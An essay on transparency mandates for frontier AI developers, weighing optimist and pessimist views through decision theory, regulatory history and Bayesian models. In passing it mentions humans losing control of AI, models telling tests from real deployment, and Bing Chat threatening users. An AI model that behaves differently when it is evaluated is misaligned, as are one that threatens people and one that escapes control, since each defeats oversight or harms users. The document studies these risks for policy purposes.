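# Transparency mandates as common ground between AI risk optimists and pessimists

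## The two camps, the evidence dilemma and what a transparency mandate requires

A transparency mandate is a law that requires developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to disclose information about their systems to the public or to a government. It does not require them to obtain approval or meet a safety standard. Lawmakers aim such mandates mostly at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. California passed one, SB 53, in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists China, the European Union and the United States among the jurisdictions that have begun to introduce disclosure, incident reporting or similar measures.

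People who disagree about much else in AI policy support these laws. Some expect advanced AI to be manageable and others fear a catastrophe, but members of both groups have reasoned that disclosure imposes little burden if the danger is small and produces the evidence society needs if the danger is large.

### What optimists and pessimists expect

Optimists expect ordinary institutions, such as courts, regulators and security teams, to keep the risks of AI manageable, though they may still think some risks are serious. Pessimists think AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe within decades, for example if humans permanently lose control of AI systems.

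Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the optimistic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because new methods must be turned into usable products, and firms must then adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Each of these stages has its own limit on how fast it can happen. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

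In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they name the drastic policies they fear: licensing regimes, government approval of each new model, limits on where researchers may move, and restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They argue that governments could partly contain nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the lead of the best models over publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding controls. They instead prefer resilience, which means reducing harm by strengthening society's defences, for instance by rewarding people who report software flaws or by improving the screening of orders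 for synthetic DNA.

The best-known forecast among the pessimists comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The group thinks this would overwhelm the limits the optimists rely on. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario, considers loss of control more likely than not if companies and countries keep racing. He expects progress to be too fast, and the work too complex, for humans to follow.

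Pessimists fear that governments will wait for proof of harm while developers race ahead in private. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed postponing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan relies partly on forcing AI companies to be more transparent.

Each label covers a range of views. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses at the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. They run from zero (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to nearly 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Optimists also differ. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among enemy ideas, while Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest heavily in defences and regret the lack of federal action on transparency.

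A survey suggests that many experts hold views between the two camps. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 AI professionals and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off, while others saw it as an agent that will develop its own drives. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because these shares add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and he drew most of his safety researchers from a single fellowship, so his percentages are a poor guide to the profession as a whole.

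Much of the disagreement is about facts. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* identifies two relevant questions: how large the effects of AI will be and how soon they will come, and whether a catastrophe could arrive without warning. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, wrote that he had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for empirical evidence would mean acting too late. The blogger Scott Alexander likened such objections to asking why anyone needs nuclear safety when no plant has yet melted down. Waiting does little harm if signs of danger appear early, but could do great harm if they don't.

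### The evidence dilemma

Governments face this choice without knowing which camp is right, a predicament Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities evolve quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. A government that acts early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected in the meantime.

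Anthropic's *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) gives an example of the first danger. It says that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help produce biological weapons, but was less sure what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It argues that detailed legislation written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main sources of risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the danger of waiting with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, which ended in an explosion.

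The evidence is slow to arrive partly because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real deployment. Companies also compete on speed, and much of the harm from a faulty system would fall on outsiders, so developers have weaker reasons to invest in safety research than society would like. Legislatures take years to pass laws that developers can make outdated in months.

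Developers also know things that others do not, including what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during training and how the model performed in internal tests. They have access to internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outside scientists cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers have little incentive to volunteer what they know. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began to threaten its users in early 2023, the company fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. A disclosure law most directly addresses this gap in knowledge between developers and everyone else, but it cannot by itself supply findings that developers do not have either.

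The camps also disagree about what counts as evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, wants lawmakers to leave existing regulation alone until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the gap between Andreessen and Yudkowsky partly to whether arguments about existential risk have any testable content. Andreessen says they have none, while Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario that he regards as testable.

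### Four kinds of rule

Lawmakers can require quite different things of a developer. A disclosure rule requires it to publish or report facts. Food labelling rules, for example, make manufacturers print the sugar content on the packet but do not limit how much sugar they add. An audit rule requires an independent party to check whether the developer's statements are true and whether its staff follow their own procedures, much as outside accountants examine a listed company's books.

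A safety standard sets in advance how safe a product must be, and a maker who falls short breaks the law. Building codes and fire standards are examples, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* credits them with saving countless lives. Approval before release is the strictest approach, since nobody may use the product until a regulator clears it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aeroplane before it flies.

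These rules also differ in who decides whether a system is safe enough. Under an approval rule, a regulator decides case by case. Under a standard, the rule-makers decide in advance. Under an audit rule, the auditor may check only whether the company keeps its commitments. A disclosure rule doesn't assign the decision to anyone in particular, so a developer that publishes an accurate account of its safety measures complies with the law even if the account is alarming.

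Writers sometimes blur the line between disclosure and audit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), for example, lists third-party evaluation among the tools of transparency. But an audit gives an outsider access to the company, while a plain disclosure rule lets the company write its own account.

### What a mandate can cover

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about SB 1047, drew up a list of possible disclosures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Together with the practices that Bengio and colleagues describe, it gives the usual contents of a mandate:

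- Safety plans describe how a developer will manage risks as its models improve, including which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, most of them without any legal duty to do so. Ball and Kokotajlo would add safety cases, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a particular model will not cause a catastrophe. The public would see a version with trade secrets removed, and no regulator would have to approve it.
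- Test results usually appear in a "system card", a document that tells readers how a developer trained and evaluated a model. Ball and Kokotajlo also want a developer to announce when a model still in development first reaches a major new capability. It would reveal that the capability exists and could keep the method to itself.
- Incident reports record cases in which the development or use of AI caused harm. Some proposals extend them to near misses and to models that a company uses only internally.
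- Training goals are the principles that a developer trains its model to follow, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models or OpenAI's Model Spec. Once these are public, users can tell an intended behaviour from a fault.
- Protection for whistleblowers produces no document of its own. It lets employees report extreme risks or broken laws without losing their jobs, and so gives outsiders some check on everything else a company publishes.

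How much of this should be compulsory, and who should see it, remains open. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that Congress require companies to disclose information about risk management, incidents and training goals. It also recommends that companies voluntarily share information about the general science of AI progress, and accepts that some sensitive material should go only to the government. Some pessimists would go much further. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) argues that full openness about AI research would be welcome because it would make alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act as people intend, far simpler to govern.

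### The no-regrets argument

A no-regrets policy is one worth having whichever forecast turns out to be true. The case for treating a transparency mandate as such a policy rests on four premises:

1. Disclosure is cheap. It costs developers little and hardly slows the useful spread of AI.
2. Disclosure is useful under every forecast. If the danger is small, the evidence helps to prevent needless laws; if it is large, the evidence gives warning.
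3. Disclosure does not prejudge later rules. A government that requires it can afterwards add stricter rules or decide against them.
4. The findings of disclosure will inform those later rules.

Simple arithmetic shows why the first two premises would appeal to both camps. Let *p* be a person's prior, the probability they give to the danger being large before seeing new evidence. Let *C* be the cost of a policy, *L* its benefit if the danger is large and *S* its benefit if the danger is small. The expected gain is then *pL* + (1 − *p*)*S* − *C*. If *L* and *S* both exceed *C*, the gain is positive for every value of *p*, so people can agree on the policy without agreeing on the danger.

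By contrast, a licensing scheme that brings benefits only if the danger is large has an *S* of zero, so it is worth having only when *p* exceeds *C* divided by *L*. If it costs 10 units and would be worth 100 in the dangerous case, that threshold is 10 percent. Someone with a prior of 2 percent should then oppose the scheme and someone with a prior of 50 percent should support it, even if they accept the same estimates of cost and benefit.

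Advocates word the premises differently. Ball and Kokotajlo call transparency "lower-downside" than other regulations. Fist and colleagues ask that any measure "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits" even if the risks prove unlikely. This test is looser than the arithmetic above, since a measure can pass it on low costs alone. The essay *Radical Optionality* lists reporting and transparency requirements among the steps that increase regulators' capacity without creating significant barriers to innovation. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by people from both camps, endorses the second premise most plainly, calling transparency beneficial "in a variety of worldviews".

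The third and fourth premises concern what happens after disclosure. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* combines them in the claim that transparency could give policymakers the evidence to determine whether further regulation is warranted. That wording suits both an optimist who expects the evidence to show that ordinary institutions are coping and a pessimist who expects it to justify slowing AI development.

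## Regulating to learn: the theory from the 1970s to its use for AI

The claim that disclosure leaves later choices open rests on reasoning economists developed in the 1970s, when they asked whether governments should build on untouched land. Scholars of technology and regulation have since studied the harder question of how a government can make sure it acts on what it learns after its first decision.

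### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a government that must decide whether to develop a natural area. It cannot restore the land once it builds, but it will learn more about what the land is worth if it waits. They showed that the government should subtract something from the expected benefits of building to account for the choice it gives up, even if it is indifferent to risk. The worth of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. In a similar result published the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will choose irreversible projects too often.

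Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of 10 if the valley behind it proves ordinary and a net loss of 8 if it proves irreplaceable, with even odds. Building now has an expected value of 1, so a planner who looks only at averages would build. But if a survey next year will show which it is, the planner can wait and build only if the valley is ordinary, which raises the expected value to 5. Waiting is worth 4 more than building now, minus any loss from the year's delay.

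Waiting gains nothing if nobody carries out the survey, or if the planner would build regardless of the results. It has option value only if someone produces the information and the decision-maker will act on it.

Both camps in the AI debate can appeal to irreversibility. Pessimists can point, for example, to losing control of a system or publishing a dangerous model's trained parameters. Optimists can answer that a licensing agency is also hard to remove once it exists. *Radical Optionality* proposes to address both concerns by avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate later. A transparency mandate suits this plan, although a developer cannot take back a trade secret it has had to publish.

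### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is built into the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* describes a political form of the dilemma, in which people accept rules more readily early on, when the effects are hard to know, than later, when there is more evidence. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, cites the business models of the large technology platforms, which regulators found very difficult to control after waiting to act.

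Early rules can also address the wrong danger. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write that authorities in the first days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, but neglected boiler explosions.

Collingridge's dilemma goes further than the evidence dilemma because a government's power to act weakens over time, even as its knowledge improves. Disclosure can help outsiders notice a problem sooner, but it does not stop firms and customers from coming to depend on the product in the meantime.

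Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call the choice between acting too early and acting too late a fallacy because it assumes that a government has only one attempt. Lawmakers can change a rule when they know more. They concede, however, that agreement on a rule is hard to reach and that institutions tend to favor stability over revision.

### "No regrets" in climate policy

The phrase "no regrets" became common in climate policy around 1990, when governments disagreed about how much the planet would warm. It described measures that would repay their cost even without any warming, such as better insulation, which saves fuel.

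Supporters of stronger action used the idea to show how much a government could do before the science was settled. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1991 that the United States could cut or offset 10 to 40 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions at low cost or at a saving. Opponents used the idea to argue that governments should take only measures that were justified on other grounds. The administration of President George H. W. Bush presented its climate policy as one of "no regrets", relying on measures it favoured for other reasons, and resisted binding targets for carbon dioxide. The climate convention that governments signed in 1992 did not include binding targets.

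The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took up both uses in its 1995 assessment, which concluded that most countries had significant no-regrets opportunities and that the risk of damage from climate change gave them reason to go further. Calling some policies "no-regrets" does not settle what else a government should do. Casper and colleagues draw a similar warning from the fossil-fuel debates of about 1985, in which calls for "evidence-based policy" helped industry play down the urgency of action and delay regulation.

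The same could happen to a transparency mandate. One legislator may vote for it as a first step, and another because it seems to make further laws unnecessary.

### Planned adaptation

A first rule can lead to better ones only if someone reopens it. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined how often American regulators do so. They use "planned adaptation" for cases in which the government commits in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and systematically tries to gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

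They collected 32 reported initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, and only five qualified. They excluded over half because they could not confirm that the review had taken place or because it had not led to substantive changes. Some of the remaining agencies changed rules without trying to find out how those rules had worked, while others learned how their rules had worked but changed nothing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for instance, published a series of reports on the effects of its past rules, but none of the staff they interviewed knew of a case in which the agency had used such a report to adjust a rule.

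Their most developed success is the regulation of particulate matter, the fine particles in polluted air. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air-quality standards every five years. In each review, EPA researchers summarise what scientists know about a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. The agency's policy officials consider whether to recommend a new standard to its head only after that check. Congress also gave the EPA more money for research on particles than the agency had asked for, and scientists drew up a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews.

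The evidence changed the rule considerably. The EPA first limited all suspended particles, mainly with visible black smoke in mind. When studies linked the smaller particles most strongly to illness, it switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Reviews of other pollutants led the agency to relax some standards and tighten others, so the process did not always favour one side. But the EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed.

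McCray and colleagues also discuss why such programmes are rare. Agencies worry that firms will not take a rule seriously if it may soon change, and they have little money for re-examining old decisions. Neither industry nor its critics campaign for regular reviews, even though both often think a rule is wrong. McCray and colleagues suggest that firms value stability above accuracy, while public-interest groups fear that firms would outspend them each time a rule was reviewed. In every case they found where an agency adopted the practice for high-stakes risks, the pressure came from outside the agency, usually from Congress.

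This history weakens the fourth premise of the no-regrets argument, because agencies and legislatures often do not revisit a rule unless they are required to. A scheduled review also leads to more evidence. McCray and colleagues point out that researchers and their funders have little reason to study a question that the government regards as closed.

### What makes a rule adaptive

The law professor Jonathan Wiener and the economist Lori Bennear brought such practices together in a general account of adaptive regulation. According to *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Harvard Kennedy School's announcement of a seminar on their work, they treat regulation as a series of decisions instead of a single one based on forecasts. Their instruments include responding to crises, running experiments, periodic review and planned adaptation. They compare these by how often review takes place, how severe the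 possible effects are, who decides, and whether the rule adjusts automatically or at someone's discretion.

An adaptive rule must specify what people will monitor, when they will review it and who may change the rule. Three American examples differ on these points. Two come from McCray and colleagues, and the third is adaptive licensing, which Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes as a way to give patients earlier access to new drugs while doctors collect better evidence about them.

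| Subject of the rule | What people monitor | When they review it | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | Research on the health effects of each pollutant | Every five years by law, often later in practice | The head of the EPA |
| Aircraft safety | Accidents and near misses | After an accident, or when a pattern appears | The Federal Aviation Administration, on the advice of separate investigators |
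| Drugs under adaptive licensing | Patients' results, through registries and electronic health records | As evidence accumulates after a conditional approval | The drug regulator, which can alter the label or licence |

Aviation shows why the people who learn often work apart from those who decide. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not certify aircraft. It used to be part of the Department of Transportation. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners in flight in 1974, critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations, and Congress made the board independent. It has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and by 2010 the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80 percent of them. The board therefore has great influence, although it cannot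 issue rules itself and relies on other bodies that can.

Monitoring also fails when the people who see a problem have no reason to report it. Under the older American system for monitoring drugs already on sale, a busy doctor had to suspect that a medicine was causing harm, doubt their own choice of treatment, and take the time to write to the regulator. AI incident reporting has a similar problem because the developer that notices a fault is usually the company the report would embarrass. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification.

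Agencies are reluctant to reopen a rule, and an automatic adjustment would avoid the need to do so. For example, a law could require independent audits once companies report more than a set number of serious incidents. That would give pessimists some assurance that evidence will lead to action. But it would also give developers a reason to report fewer incidents, and both camps would have to agree on the threshold before seeing the evidence.

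A plain disclosure law provides for monitoring but may not set review dates or specify who must respond. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, give a reason to settle these matters in advance. Every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, yet progress has been slow. Bennear and Wiener attribute this partly to a mismatch between the purpose of a review and the institutions that carry it out. The purpose may be to check that a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn something for use elsewhere.

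### Regulating to learn and "regulatory learning"

"Regulating to learn", which is not a standard term, here means making rules whose first purpose is to produce knowledge for later decisions. Casper and colleagues come closest to the idea, arguing that the first objective of AI regulation must be to help people identify, study and deliberate about the risks. They discuss 15 regulatory goals that would serve this objective and find substantial gaps in every jurisdiction they examined, including the European Union, China and the United States.

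"Regulatory learning" is a more established term, and officials often use it more narrowly, for small trials such as regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under the supervision of a regulator, which sees how its rules work on a real case. Ahern also includes pilot regulations, which a government tries before adopting them widely. In her view, the advantage of such trials is that they give quick feedback and limit the harm to both sides if they fail. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, requires member states to set up sandboxes, as *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) notes.

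A regulator running a sandbox usually has a rule already and wants to know how to apply it to a new product, while a legislature that requires disclosure may not yet know whether it needs a further rule. Firms also have to apply to join a sandbox, and one with something to hide has little reason to do so, whereas a disclosure mandate covers every developer that meets its definition.

Some scholars extend "regulatory learning" to whole laws, which brings it much closer to regulating to learn. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act should be seen for now as a way to find out which technical and legal measures a complete framework needs, rather than as such a framework itself. They accept that it may seem premature to regulate while those measures are immature, but answer that the Act gives everyone a concrete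 reason to develop them quickly. *MARLA* (2026) likewise treats reporting under the Act, including reports of serious incidents, as one stage in a cycle that ends with learning and adaptation. Regulators can also learn from the form of the reports, by discovering which details are useful and which merely burden companies.

The AI Act is still a poor model for a pure transparency mandate, because it sets technical requirements for high-risk systems and lets authorities order a provider to withdraw a system that fails to meet them. Developers therefore have to comply with a full safety regime while regulators are still learning what it should contain. A disclosure-only law is meant to avoid that burden.

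A government also has to pass what individual officials learn to the people who write the rules. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* observes that learning by individuals may be too weak to start learning in society at large. The European Commission's revision of the Act shows that lawmakers may also reopen a rule for reasons other than learning. The Commission announced the revision in autumn 2025, before the Act had come fully into force, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence behind it. To the extent that those commentators are right, McCray and colleagues would class the revision as change without learning.

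Regulating to learn also requires legislators to tolerate uncertainty. Hurwitz and Manne (2020) describe regulation as a "discovery process" and contrast it with Congress's usual demand that agencies reduce or overcome uncertainty before they act.

### Gans's case for learning through adoption

All these schemes assume a government can learn by requiring information, but some economists and sceptics of regulation think society learns mainly by using a technology. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that nobody can foresee everything generative AI will do once people use it in complex settings, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would put more effort into redress and insurance for people who are harmed, and less into risk assessments that presume knowledge nobody has.

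The economist Gans (2024) models a similar intuition mathematically in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. The planner assigns a prior probability *μ* to AI being harmful, in which case it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner values the second period at a fraction *δ* of the first.

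The crucial assumption is about how harm comes to light. If AI is harmful, the probability that the planner finds out in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. With no adoption there is no evidence, and with full adoption the planner is certain to learn the truth. If harm appears and adoption is reversible, the planner abandons AI in the second period. Full adoption at the start is therefore worth

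*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing in the second period if AI has turned out to be safe. The total is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his expression for the payoff gives a plus.) Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and *δ* is 0.9. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. When adoption itself reveals the harm, the limit rises to about 39 percent. So a planner may adopt AI to find out whether it is harmful, even when they expect it to do more harm than good.

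If the planner cannot undo what it adopts in the first period, then with the same numbers, immediate full adoption is best only when the probability is below about 15 percent. At 20 percent the planner should start with roughly 70 percent of full adoption, and at 27 percent with about 45 percent. Irreversibility makes a hopeful planner more careful, as Arrow and Fisher's reasoning would suggest, but a mildly pessimistic planner should still adopt partially because it may learn from doing so.

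Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm at a rate that does not depend on how many people use AI. In his comparison, a planner is optimistic if they would adopt AI even without learning more, and pessimistic otherwise.

| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By adopting AI | Adopt faster | Optimistic planner adopts more slowly; pessimistic planner may adopt faster |
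| By laboratory tests | No change | Optimistic planner adopts more slowly; pessimistic planner makes no change |

The model weakens the case for a general pause, because a government that stops adoption may also stop new evidence from emerging. The limits of laboratory tests also support Gans's argument, since these tests can show a system's direct effects but may miss how students, workers or voters change their behaviour once everyone has it.

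But the model fits some harms much better than others. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which resemble the harms of earlier information technology, and he sets aside most worries about catastrophe as concerns about future systems. If the first clear sign of danger is itself a catastrophe, learning from adoption comes too late to prevent it. He also considers a single planner and leaves out competing firms, which may gain by hiding what they have learned.

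Disclosure matters even where the model fits well, because Gans's planner treats the absence of bad news as good news, and a real regulator can do that only if companies report the harm they see. Suppose we extend the model so that when full adoption would have exposed harm, the planner hears of it only half the time. With the numbers used above and reversible adoption, full adoption is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm is at most about 30 percent, down from about 39 percent. People who favour rapid adoption as a way to learn therefore have their own reason to support incident reporting.

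The model also complicates the optimists' preference for resilience. When planners learn through reversible adoption, defences that limit the damage also make learning about it less valuable, because there is less damage left to avoid. An optimist who trusts society's defences may therefore care less about new evidence than one who doubts them.

### What "no regrets" requires

Learning has a cost, which is justified only if someone makes better decisions as a result. Doremus argues in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that natural resource managers should adopt an adaptive approach only where it promises to improve results enough to justify its extra cost, and that they should analyse the prospects for learning before they commit to it.

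The following invented example applies her test to AI. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, and disclosure reduces the payoff by 2 units whether or not anyone uses the information.

| Policy | Payoff if AI is benign | Payoff if AI is dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rule | 100 | −100 |
| Disclosure followed by timely action | 98 | 0 |
| Disclosure without action | 98 | −102 |
| Immediate restriction | 60 | 20 |

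This comparison assumes for now that there are no false alarms, so disclosure never leads to restrictions if AI is benign. If *p* is again the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected payoffs are 100 − 200*p* with no rule, 98 − 98*p* with disclosure and certain action, and 60 − 40*p* with immediate restriction. Disclosure is the best of the three when *p* is between about 2 and 66 percent. Below that range, having no rule is best, and above it, immediate restriction is best.

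The range is this wide only because the example assumes that the government will act in time if AI is dangerous. Let *a* be the chance that it does. Disclosure is then better than no rule only if 102 × *a* × *p* is greater than 2. For someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous, *a* must be more than about 20 percent. If the government would never act, disclosure is 2 units worse than no rule, however likely the danger is.

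A pessimist needs still more confidence that the government will act in time to choose disclosure, because restriction is a serious alternative. At a 50 percent probability of danger, immediate restriction has an expected payoff of 40, which disclosure matches only if the chance of timely action is at least 82 percent. A pessimist who doubts that officials would act on a warning should prefer to restrict AI now, even if they agree that disclosure is informative and imposes little burden.

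False alarms matter most to optimists. Suppose that timely action is certain in the dangerous case, but that misleading evidence sometimes leads to restrictions in the benign case, which lower the payoff there from 98 to 60. At a 10 percent probability of danger, disclosure loses its advantage over having no rule once the chance of a false alarm passes about 24 percent. An optimist may therefore accept the small burden of writing reports and still oppose a mandate, for fear that lawmakers would respond to the reports with needless restrictions.

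Strictly, a no-regrets policy must do at least as well as having no rule, whether the danger is large or small. Disclosure does not meet that standard in this example, because it leaves society 2 units worse off than no rule would if AI is benign. It is better called a low-regret policy. If action is certain to follow, disclosure is at most 20 units worse than the best policy for whichever case arises, while restriction can be 40 units worse and no rule 120.

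Disclosure would pass the strict test if its benefits that did not depend on a catastrophe were worth at least 2 units. Customers might choose products more wisely, for example, or engineers might learn from one another's faults. If these benefits were worth 3 units, disclosure would be better than no rule at every probability of danger, even if the government never acted.

A firm sceptic needs benefits of this kind to justify a transparency mandate. In one forecasting exercise, a group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. At the sceptics' figure, disclosure that is sure to lead to action has an expected benefit of about 0.12 units in this example, against a cost of 2. Someone with that forecast may still have good reasons, other than preventing a catastrophe, to support a mandate.

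## 2020 to 2024: whether shared evidence brings opposed forecasters together

A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and one who puts it at 0.12 percent may both want developers to publish their test results, because each expects the results to persuade the other. Economists have worked out when that expectation is reasonable. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, looked for evidence that would bring real pessimists and sceptics closer to agreement.

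Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If each person knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal, even when the two people have seen different evidence. Liang (2022) sets out the proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later showed that people can arrive at equal estimates by announcing their current ones to each other in turn. Optimists and pessimists about AI have published their estimates and read each other's, yet they remain far apart. Either they do not reason as the theorem assumes, or they began with different priors.

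### Why both can want the same test

In *Information Validates the Prior* (2020), Kartik, Lee and Suen proved that, under certain conditions, a person expects a more informative test to move the estimate of someone with a different prior closer, on average, to the first person's prior. Both people also expect the test to narrow the gap between them.

Suppose a test gives a warning with probability 0.9 if AI is dangerous and 0.09 if it is not, and the optimist and the pessimist both accept these invented figures. A warning is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies each person's odds of danger by ten. The pessimist's probability of danger rises from 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) to 71 percent (odds of 10 to 4).

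| | Pessimist's probability of danger | Sceptic's probability of danger | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the test | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| After a warning | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| After no warning | 2.7% | 0.013% | 2.7 |

Neither person expects the evidence to change their estimate on average. The pessimist starts at 20 percent and sees a 25 percent chance of a warning. A warning would raise the estimate to 71 percent, and no warning would lower it to 2.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 20 percent. Anyone who expected the evidence to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.

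But each expects the other's forecast to move, because they disagree about how likely a warning is. The sceptic puts the chance of a warning at only 9 percent, and so expects the pessimist's forecast to fall to about 9 percent on average. The pessimist expects the sceptic's forecast to rise, but only to about 0.3 percent.

With a better test, each would expect the other to move further. If the test gave a warning 99 percent of the time when AI was dangerous and 1 percent of the time when it was not, the sceptic would expect the pessimist to fall to about 1.3 percent, and the pessimist would expect the sceptic to rise to about 2.2 percent. If the test were perfect, each would expect the other's estimate to match their own prior on average. These expectations conflict even though both people have reasoned correctly from their priors.

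The theorem concerns averages, and a particular result can drive people apart. With the first test, a warning widens the gap from 20 points to 70. Both forecasters multiply their odds by ten, so the pessimist's odds remain about 208 times the sceptic's. It would take three independent warnings to bring the sceptic above 50 percent, and by then the pessimist would be at 99.6 percent. One alarming disclosure is therefore unlikely to convert firm sceptics. Before the result is known, the pessimist in this example expects the test to shrink the gap only from 19.9 points to 19.7, while the sceptic expects it to shrink to 8.8.

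### When the theorem holds

The theorem requires both people to update by Bayes' rule, know each other's priors and agree on how likely each result is in each possible state of the world. These conditions are enough if there are only two states, such as dangerous and benign. If danger comes in several degrees, the theorem requires two more conditions. For any two degrees, the pessimist must give relatively more weight to the worse one than the optimist does. The possible results must also run from reassuring to alarming, so that a more alarming result always favours the worse of any two degrees.

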